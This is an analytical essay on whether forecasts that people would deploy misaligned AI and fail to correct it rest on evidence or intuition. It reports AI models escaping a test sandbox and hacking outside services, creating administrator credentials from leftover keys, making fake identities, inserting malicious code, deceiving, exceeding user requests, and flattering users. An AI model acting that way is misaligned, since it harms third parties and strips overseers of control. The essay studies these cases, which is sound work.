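Carlsmith thinks an engineered virus is a better comparison for AI than a plane, because a virus that escapes can spread and become harder to contain. He finds the safety record of high-security laboratories, nuclear plants and weapons facilities "very far from comforting". Unlike a virus, a capable AI system might also predict what the people trying to contain it will do next.

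Cloning and nuclear power suggest that people are cautious with dangerous technologies, while leaded petrol and asbestos, which companies sold for decades after doctors had warned about them, suggest the opposite. Because the choice of cases can determine the conclusion, estimating how often caution wins would require setting the rules for inclusion first. For example, a study could take every profitable technology that experts called dangerous before it was in wide use, and count how often governments restrained it in time. Carlsmith offers his cases as illustrations and doesn't attempt a count.

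### No base rate for the final outcome

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Nobody can calculate one for permanent human disempowerment, which has never happened and by definition could happen only once. Nobody can calculate one for the non-correction step either, because that step is conditional on misaligned AI having already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, which has also never happened.

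Laplace's rule of succession is a classic formula for estimating probabilities from short records. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance of happening next time at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no trials, the rule gives 1/2 for any event, so that answer contains no information about AI.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks smaller failures with a monitor that labels events in news articles as AI incidents or hazards. One entry, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), covers a breach in July 2026. With enough entries, a researcher could estimate how often companies release faulty systems and how quickly they withdraw them.

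Estimating the number of trillion-dollar failures from a record of small ones requires a further assumption about how much rarer failures become as they get more costly. Suppose there have been 1,000 failures that each cost at least $1 million. If failures ten times as costly are always a tenth as common, the expected number costing at least $1 trillion is 0.001. If they are always a third as common, the expected number is about 1.4. A record of small failures doesn't show which pattern would hold for failures a million times as costly.

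The record also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. If 20 systems misbehave, and their developers notice 10 and fix all 10, the record shows a 100% correction rate when the true rate is 50%. Decisions not to release a model are also easy to miss, because a company can shelve a model without telling anybody.

### What forecasters could see by 2023

People who made estimates between 2021 and 2023 could draw on all of these historical cases, but they had little evidence from AI itself. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public example of misaligned power-seeking outside toy environments. The superforecasters gave their final answers earlier in 2023, before the review came out, so they had no more evidence of this kind than it covered.

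There was much better evidence for specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers literally specified but not what they wanted. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. Some systems in real use had similar faults. One health-care screening system rated Black patients as less sick than they were because its makers had trained it to predict spending, and less money is spent on Black patients. So people had already deployed systems that had the wrong objectives and caused harm, though these systems did not seek power.

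Hadshar thought that AI systems might not yet be capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. If so, the lack of examples of power-seeking was only weak evidence that later systems would be safe. The review left disempowerment outside its scope and did not examine how companies or governments respond to warnings. The AI evidence available in 2023 contained very little about how people decide whether to deploy AI systems or correct them.

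### An update that OpenAI released and withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

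OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on a Friday. By Sunday staff could see that the model had become too sycophantic, and that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This is a small example of what Carlsmith feared about deployment. OpenAI had an attractive product and a vague warning, and it trusted the favourable numbers. But the warning was only an impression of the model's manner, so the case is weak evidence about how OpenAI would respond to a clear sign of danger. OpenAI also promised to treat deception and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch. Before that, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. A forecaster who expects OpenAI to keep that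 promise should assign a lower probability to the deployment step.

The quick rollback justifies slightly more confidence in correction, but this case was easy because users could see the fault, an older version was ready, and the model did nothing to prevent its replacement. The sycophancy was also probably not power-seeking. Hadshar had considered whether sycophancy might count, since flattery can win influence, but thought it probably came from imitating the training text. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which would make the fault closer to specification gaming than to a bid for influence.

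### The breakout of July 2026

A much more serious failure came in July 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into four unnamed services and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did most of the intruding. OpenAI's explanation, reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026), is that the models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests.

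In 2021 Carlsmith listed breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorised access to resources among possible early warning shots, and the July breach included both. His definition of misaligned power-seeking doesn't require a system to seek power for its own sake, so gaining access to pass a test could qualify. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. Such an agent is still far from a system with a lasting plan to gain influence over people.

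The breach was also what Carlsmith called an unintentional deployment, which he did not consider the main risk. A forecaster who had given unintentional deployment little weight might now raise their probability for the deployment step.

OpenAI's response to the breach is mixed evidence. Axios reported that the company had seen warning signs weeks earlier and that its training may have accidentally reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated the research model, as Fortune (2026) reported, and paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it used the time to isolate its systems better and expand monitoring, and it held back some larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's failure to act on the earlier warning signs is a reason to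 raise the estimated probability of deployment, while the pause and the new safeguards are reasons to lower it.

OpenAI turned off a system that had escaped. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had given only a 5% chance that, by 2030, developers would try to disable a costly AI system after it sought power, and this case comes close to that. But OpenAI stopped the system only after it had broken into other organisations' computers, so the case is only partly reassuring.

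Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions escapes in tests at Anthropic and Meta similar to OpenAI's. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Calculating a rate would also require the number of test runs.

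Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its two-week pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's pause shows that competition does not always prevent caution, but two weeks is a small sacrifice. Anthropic's position shows that a rival may keep going when one company stops, though Anthropic may also have been right about its safeguards.

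### Releasing one model and shelving the next

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI released the model two days after the announcement, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

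OpenAI therefore knowingly deployed a model with dangerous abilities, but only after spending time making it safer. Whether that should raise or lower the estimate for the deployment step depends on how well the safeguards work. To test Astra, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

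That is a large improvement on a known problem, but it is weaker evidence about problems nobody has seen yet, because developers tend to concentrate on the failure they have just had. A more capable model may also be better at recognising a trap.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the reports did not link this model to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had accessed government websites.

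This decision gives the strongest support of any here for a lower forecast of deployment. OpenAI was in a close race, but it gave up a planned release because of the model's behaviour, as it had promised in 2025. Suppose a forecaster thought that a careful developer would shelve such a model 90% of the time and a careless one 45% of the time, and that OpenAI was equally likely to be either. The decision would raise the forecaster's probability that OpenAI is careful from 50% to 67%.

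The effect on the deployment step should be smaller than that. The damage could come from the least careful developer, and OpenAI's caution is only weak evidence about the others. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it had less to lose by waiting. And this model failed its tests, whereas Carlsmith was mainly worried about systems that pass them and seek power later.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. Outsiders could not tell from the release whether OpenAI had fixed the underlying problem, which would make this a successful correction of a weak system, or had only trained the new model to pass the tests.

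### Weak models and unreleased ones

AI systems may so far have been too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their developers did, so several years of widespread use without one don't show that developers are careful. If so, the deployment step becomes more likely as models improve, unless the safeguards improve too. OpenAI wrote in September that its monitoring cannot replace good alignment as capabilities increase.

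Keeping a model from the public does not remove the risk. A model OpenAI had never released did most of the intruding in July, and OpenAI accepts that misaligned models can cause harm during internal development. Withholding a dangerous model therefore justifies a lower probability for the deployment step only if the company also contains the model well.

### Stopping a system that resists

OpenAI corrected the systems in these cases by fairly ordinary means, restoring an older version of GPT-4o, deactivating the research model and keeping GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Its announcements give no sign that the systems tried to prevent these decisions. The closest case to resistance may be one that Axios describes, in which another internal model found security keys left over from earlier agents' activity and used them to create a new administrator credential. A system that can create its own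 credentials is harder to lock out, even if this one was only trying to finish a test.

A good record of stopping weak systems could mislead a forecaster. Suppose developers had stopped all of the last 20 systems that misbehaved. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of failing to stop the next one would be 1/22, or about 5%, the same as the superforecasters' final answer on the non-correction step. But that step covers only cases in which early correction has already failed, and the systems in those cases would probably be unusually good at avoiding correction.

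Early corrections are therefore evidence mostly about whether misaligned AI would be deployed. They bear on whether it would then go uncorrected only to the extent that people learn from them, for instance by building better monitoring or practising shutdowns, and that what they learn still works on a system that hides or copies itself.

The main published estimates of Carlsmith's two steps all predate the AI decisions of 2025 and 2026. In his 2022 note, Carlsmith revised only his total. The superforecasters' answers from May 2023 appear to be the latest revised estimates of the steps, and none of the invited reviewers seems to have published new figures for them since.

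It isn't obvious whether forecasters should raise or lower their estimates for the two human steps. The July breach is evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable and are hard to align, which would make the first and third premises more likely. But the estimates for the human steps already assume those premises, so a forecaster could become much more worried overall without changing either estimate. Anonymous 1 gave 10% on deployment, reasoning that warning shots would prompt people to prevent a disaster. Some warning shots have now occurred, but OpenAI paused part of its training for only two weeks and then released a more capable model.

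## Whether the numbers rest on evidence or intuition

Carlsmith, the invited reviewers and the superforecasters all answered Carlsmith's own questions about whether people would deploy misaligned AI and fail to stop it. Bates reworded those questions, and the XPT and the adversarial collaboration asked about much more extreme outcomes, so their figures don't belong in the same table as the first three sets of forecasts.

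| Group | Deployment step: median (middle half) | Non-correction step: median (middle half) | Median product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Eleven invited reviewers | 65% (40% to 90%) | 50% (20% to 80%) | 20% |
| 21 superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | 30% (5% to 50%) | 13.5% (1% to 29%) | 1.6% |
| Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 | 25% | 5% | – |

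The reviewers' row omits Soares, who gave his figures off the cuff. The last row has only group medians, so it can't show how much individual estimates differed.

The spread in odds is the ratio of a group's upper-quartile odds to its lower-quartile odds. The quartiles are the third and ninth lowest answers for the eleven reviewers, and the sixth and sixteenth for the 21 superforecasters. The ratio is 14 for the reviewers and 19 for the superforecasters on deployment, and 16 and 40 on non-correction.

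Many spreadsheets interpolate between neighbouring answers instead. That gives 7 for the reviewers on deployment and 10 on non-correction, compared with 19 and 41 for the superforecasters. The reviewers' figures drop so much because there are few reviewers and their neighbouring answers are far apart. The 7 also depends on counting Anonymous 2's "over 80%" as exactly 80%, and counting it as 90% would make it 11. Moving the lower boundary by one person would change the superforecasters' 19 to 13 or 32. The superforecasters clearly disagree more than the reviewers about non-correction, but the difference on deployment could easily be due to the method.

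### Which steps divide people most

The first of these methods gives the following spreads for all six premises.

| Premise | Invited reviewers | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 8 | 17 |
| Incentives | 4 | 8 |
| Alignment difficulty | 7 | 4 |
| Deployment step | 14 | 19 |
| Non-correction step | 16 | 40 |
| Catastrophe | 21 | 196 |

Both groups disagree more about each human step than about any of the first three premises. The contrast is weaker among the nine reviewers whose usable figures were all at least 1%. When each reviewer's probabilities are multiplied together, the resulting odds differ by a factor of 60 for the human steps and 44 for the first three premises. The greater disagreement about the human steps could mean that forecasters have evidence about technology and only intuitions about people, but it does not prove it.

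But the last premise divides both groups even more, and it is mostly an ethical question. Forecasters also have to assume more premises for each later question. Someone who forgets to do so will answer far too low, and the error grows with each question. So the wide spread on the human steps could be partly due to their position as the fourth and fifth of six.

### Why two forecasters might differ

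The amount of disagreement among forecasters doesn't show whether their numbers rest on evidence or intuition. Suppose two forecasters each study ten past technologies, chosen at random from a much longer list. One finds that people were reckless in two cases, and the other finds six. Under Laplace's rule they would answer 25% and 58%, a fourfold difference in odds, although both answers come entirely from evidence. Forecasters can also agree without evidence. Several people with no information might all answer 50%, and some of the four reviewers who repeated Carlsmith's 80% on incentives may have seen no reason to change it.

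Forecasters can differ because they read the question differently, know different facts, weigh the same facts differently, or give answers that vary from day to day. There is some evidence on each of these reasons.

Some forecasters misread the questions, but this may not explain much of the spread. AI experts 4 and 9 seem to have given overall probabilities instead of the conditional ones requested. If so, correcting both would raise the superforecasters' median for non-correction from 13.5% to 20%. It would also widen the spread, with the odds across the middle half of forecasts differing by a factor of 49 instead of 40.

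The different facts that forecasters cite probably explain less of their disagreement than they seem to. Aschenbrenner wrote about vaccine regulators and Soares about laboratory research on viruses, but each could have learned the other's facts in a few minutes, and their estimates probably still would not have converged.

Forecasters can weigh the same facts very differently. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds of disaster, and both know that nuclear accidents made people cautious while climate warnings mostly didn't. One divides the odds by four for the nuclear case and doubles them for the climate case, which gives a 33% chance of disaster. The other divides by two and multiplies by four, which gives 67%.

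Inconsistency within one person may be the most underrated of these causes. Carlsmith's central estimate of the total probability moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. That elevenfold change in odds is about as large as the reviewers' spread on either human step. The comparison is rough, because a total built from six steps should vary more than a single step, but it makes a tenfold difference between two people much weaker evidence that their worldviews clash.

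Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a statistical model that separates bias, information and noise in forecasts. But researchers can measure the information in a forecast only by comparing it with what happened, which nobody can yet do for the human steps. The paper also suggests using simulated worlds to train forecasters to tell stable systems, which correct themselves, from unstable ones, which can quickly get out of control. Aschenbrenner and Soares could agree on every historical fact and still disagree about which kind of system the world would be.

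### Sorting the reasons

If forecasters base their estimates on evidence, they should cite cases or data, and those with similar reasons should give similar estimates. The probabilities they give for each step should also be consistent with their overall estimates. They should change their estimates when they learn a new fact in discussion or when relevant events occur. None of these tests is conclusive, but together they are more informative than the spread of estimates.

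The reasons reviewers gave for expecting caution or recklessness can be sorted into four categories. A documented case describes a real decision about a technology and uses it to predict how people will treat AI. An analogy compares AI with something else without describing such a decision. An argument from incentives relies on what people stand to gain or lose, or on how many of them could act. Any other claim about what people would do is a bare judgment. A reason that fits several categories goes in the first of them, in the order listed here, and each reviewer goes in the first category that fits any of their reasons. Claims about the AI itself, such as how hard alignment will be, don't count.

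| Kind of reason | Examples from all the groups | Invited reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documented case | Vaccine approvals during the pandemic; gain-of-function research after it; the millennium bug | Aschenbrenner, Soares |
| Analogy | China and Amazon as misaligned agents; chimpanzees too useful to leave in the laboratory | None |
| Argument from incentives | Many developers, any of whom could be careless; a military with nothing to gain from faster decisions | Lifland, Anonymous 1 |
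| Bare judgment | Someone will always keep a human in the loop; civilisation will respond inadequately | Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Nanda, Tarsney, Anonymous 2 |

Garfinkel, Thorstad and Wallace don't appear in this sorting because their main objections were about the AI or the wording of the questions. For many of the other reviewers, the sorting relies on Carlsmith's summaries, which reduce a whole review to a few lines, so it probably understates how much evidence they used. Still, Aschenbrenner and Soares each chose a few striking episodes and then gave a number, without counting how often people had been cautious or reckless.

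Counting past cases seems to help on ordinary forecasting questions. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to analyse the reasons people gave for their forecasts in several geopolitical tournaments. The best forecasters more often compared an event with similar past events and engaged more with opposing views. When asked whether North Korea would launch a longer-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues would generally expect the second forecaster to be more accurate, though they accept that a shrewd reading of one leader can beat a careless comparison. Most of the reasons in the table resemble the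 first forecaster's.

A weak rationale is only weak evidence of a bad forecast. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score more than 55,000 rationales on sixty features, including reliance on gut feeling, analogies and statistics. The combined score had a correlation of only 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, so it accounted for under 4% of the variation. The correlation rose to 0.51 when results were averaged over each forecaster's many questions. The scores were better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones. Human readers did worse than the model in that tournament, partly because they preferred long rationales, although length was essentially unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts.

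Forecasters may also write short rationales because they lack time. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that nearly all tournaments have thirty or more questions, so few people can spend ten hours on each. XPT participants had 59 questions. Some participants may have known of relevant cases without writing them down.

### Similar reasons, different numbers

The reviewers' reasons help predict which of them were optimists. Aschenbrenner, Anonymous 1 and Anonymous 2 all expected people to respond well to trouble, and multiplying each reviewer's probabilities for the two human steps gives 13%, 9% and below 1%. Soares and Kokotajlo expected warnings to be missing or wasted, and the same calculation gives 90% and 86%.

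Among the optimists, though, the odds differ by a factor of at least 15, and their stated reasons don't explain the difference. Lifland and Wallace also arrived at nearly the same product, 72% and 71%, for different reasons. Lifland worried about the number of developers, while Wallace's recorded objections were all about the AI.

Drawing on documented cases didn't lead forecasters to agree either. Aschenbrenner and Soares both drew on the pandemic, yet the odds implied by the products of their probabilities differ by a factor of about 60. The cases may have shaped their views, or they may have chosen cases to illustrate views they already held. We can't tell which from the rationales, because people usually write them while deciding on a number or afterward.

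### Consistency, debate and news

Twelve of the 21 superforecasters gave totals that matched their estimates for the individual steps, but most of them had probably just multiplied those estimates together. Consistency suggests that a forecaster was careful, not that the estimates rest on evidence. AI expert 8's answers, for example, were perfectly consistent and put the total at 0.000002%.

Inconsistency is common on much easier questions, so it isn't a sign of unusual ignorance. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in Spain in April 2019 about three decisions that might come within thirty days: whether Theresa May would call an election, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court tournament. Participants first estimated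 the probability of each decision directly. They then estimated how likely success would have to be for the person to act, and how likely success actually was.

If someone thinks May needs a 40% chance of winning before she calls an election, and that she has a 60% chance, they should consider an election more likely than not. About 30% of the answers broke this rule, and nearly 64% of participants broke it at least once. When Gomez and colleagues asked people again to state the probability directly, most repeated their first answer, including many whose answers were inconsistent.

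Debate changed forecasts little in the XPT and the adversarial collaboration. Participants may have had no evidence to offer one another, or they may have already known the same evidence and weighed it differently. The superforecasters' median for non-correction did fall during Good Judgment's project, but the newcomers may account for that. If discussion was responsible, the medians don't show which facts or arguments changed people's minds.

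There is little evidence yet on whether forecasters change their estimates in response to new events. A few participants in the adversarial collaboration became less worried when politicians started paying attention to AI, which is a sensible response to evidence about human behaviour. Nobody seems to have asked the original forecasters again about the steps that depend on human behaviour since OpenAI's breach and its decision to shelve a model.

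The evidence from these tests is limited, but it supports the same conclusion. Forecasters had reasons for expecting people to be careful or careless, and some of those reasons came from real events, but they almost always chose a particular number by intuition. The same reasons could support 15% or 50% about equally well.

### Should governments ignore the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates like these should not guide policy. They reason that a government must justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, so if it relies on a probability, it must be able to explain where the probability came from.

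Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster can convince a sceptic. The forecaster can generalise from past cases, as a car insurer does from the accidents of similar drivers, derive the number from a reliable theory, or ask for trust on the strength of a good record. For asteroids, scientists can do a bit of the first two, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no adequate theory, which leaves only trust. They call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

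They also don't think a track record could justify that trust. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows and reports the true probability of an event. A second also knows it, but never gives an answer below 1%. The first is better, but if the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would come out ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. This is because the two forecasters rarely give different answers, and when they do, the difference barely affects their scores.

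This is a strong objection to trusting anyone who says that the total risk is 0.01% rather than 1%, but a much weaker one for the human steps, where many estimates are far from zero. Suppose the true rate for some kind of decision is 30%, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 65%. After about twenty such decisions, we could be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. For the deployment step, it is hard to find twenty decisions that are similar enough.

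Past cases are also more useful here than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests, because the deployment step depends partly on how companies treat a profitable product with known faults, and companies have faced that decision many times. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the industrial revolution provides almost no evidence about whether anyone could lose control of a superintelligent system. Their argument applies better to the non-correction step, which starts with an AI disaster larger than any so far. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, likewise doubts that a trend in deaths from today's AI could provide much evidence about later technology or society's reaction to it.

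Narayanan and Kapoor also read the XPT rationales and found that the forecasters were speculating as ordinary people do, without special evidence or models. The sorting above mostly supports that description. They suggest that the estimates are probably too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible for some groups but fits the superforecasters poorly, since their estimates on both human steps were far below those of the invited reviewers.

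Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development and say that it would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. They had already answered part of this by arguing that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has the burden of proof. But that is a political principle that someone who puts more weight on preventing disaster could reasonably reject.

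Another reader pointed out that if a large asteroid were heading for Earth and people were almost certain to divert it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be a terrible mistake to conclude that nobody needed to divert it. The same problem applies to the human steps, because a superforecaster who gives 5% to the non-correction step may be assuming that governments will act forcefully. If so, a government that did less because of the 5% would make the forecast too low.

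### What a rough number is good for

Carlsmith gave probabilities because he thought they communicated his views better than words such as "significant risk", and would make disagreement more productive. An example from Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay supports him. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, listeners would not have known that she put the risk as high as 15%.

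For the steps that depend on what people do, the numbers have helped reveal disagreements, even if it would be reckless to use them in a cost-benefit calculation. Without them, Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 would both seem to trust society to respond, and readers wouldn't notice that only one of them expects a trillion-dollar disaster first.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because people can track who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for questions that resolve, but it can't show who was right about whether people would fail to stop a misaligned AI. Forecasters who are accurate about AI progress also may not be accurate about how people will respond to it.

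Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suggested that good forecasters may be better than others mainly at weighing considerations. If he is right, an unexplained, intuitive number could still be a good one, and sorting forecasters' reasons will miss much of what they know. But such skill usually comes from feedback, and nobody has had feedback on forecasts of whether people would deploy misaligned AI and fail to stop it.

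Long-range political forecasts show that such skill is possible. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, which depends partly on whether governments will acquire a dangerous technology. That is some reason to listen to people who know AI companies and regulators well, but not to trust their exact figures, because nuclear specialists, unlike them, had decades of government decisions to learn from.

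### When splitting a question helps

Some of the trouble might come from splitting the question into steps. Carlsmith defended doing so because a single question can hide how many things have to happen. In research on estimation, splitting a problem sometimes greatly improves accuracy and sometimes reduces it.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated its parts, which the researchers then multiplied. The table shows the typical factor by which people were wrong for four of the quantities.

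| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car accidents a year in the United States | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the United States a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting helped in five of the six problems whose answers were in the millions or more, where people have little feel for the numbers. It hurt in three of the four with small answers. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that very small quantities, such as a one-in-ten-million risk, may be similarly difficult. This gives some reason to split the total risk if it is tiny, but less reason to divide the deployment step further, since 30% or 65% is an ordinary probability.

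They give two further conditions. The first is that the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole. This was not true of the Argentine immigrants, and it is doubtful for the non-correction step, because forecasters have to imagine a world in which four unfamiliar things have already happened. The second is that the errors in the parts should not be strongly correlated, since two overestimates of 20% multiply to an overestimate of 44%. Both human steps depend on the same companies and governments. If someone trusts these too much and gives each step two thirds of the right probability, the product will be less than half of what it should be.

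Even this evidence is indirect. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* found almost no tests of the method Carlsmith uses, multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no steps. Most of the relevant studies concern quantities or sales trends. The essay quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who warn that splitting a question can reduce accuracy if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the original, or if answering so many questions tires people out.

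The experiment by Gomez and colleagues comes closer because it was about other people's decisions. Participants estimated a person's chance of success and the minimum chance that person would require before acting. The researchers combined the two estimates in several ways. Under the strictest rule, a person acts whenever the chance of success exceeds the minimum. If May required a 40% chance and had a 60% chance, this rule put the probability of an election at 100%. A softer rule divided 60% by the sum of the two figures, which gave 60%, and another gave 55%.

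The strict rule was less accurate than people's direct answers, while the softer rules were more accurate. But the softer rules may have done better mostly because they avoid extreme forecasts. The one that gave 55% can never go below 27% or above 73%, which protects badly informed people from large errors. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than answering 50% every time. There were 288 sets of answers but only three events, so a different choice of events could have reversed the result.

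For the deployment step, this suggests asking separately how much risk a developer would accept and how much risk it would think it was taking. Forecasters might then give better reasons, since companies' past conduct is evidence about the first and their safety tests are evidence about the second. But they would still need a rule for combining the answers, and the experiment shows that a bad rule can turn good estimates into a bad forecast.

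### Giving more weight to better judges

Another approach, structured expert judgment, tests which experts to trust without breaking the question into parts. Researchers first ask the experts questions to which only the researchers know the answers. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) asked about past changes in food prices, then gave the most weight in its combined forecast of future prices to the experts whose answers had been most accurate and informative.

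Roger Cooke developed this method, which scored better than weighting all the experts equally in 44 of 45 studies, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). But the researchers who made the comparison scored the results with the same formula that sets Cooke's weights, which may have favoured his method.

Testing forecasters also takes many questions that have known answers and suit the subject. Experts on food prices can be tested on past prices, but people forecasting whether misaligned AI would be deployed and not stopped would need to be tested on past decisions to release or withdraw dangerous AI. Until recently there were hardly any such decisions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a warning by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is well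 calibrated. An expert is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Bolger and Rowe said researchers would need 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. The XPT had 38 resolved short-term questions, most of them about other subjects.
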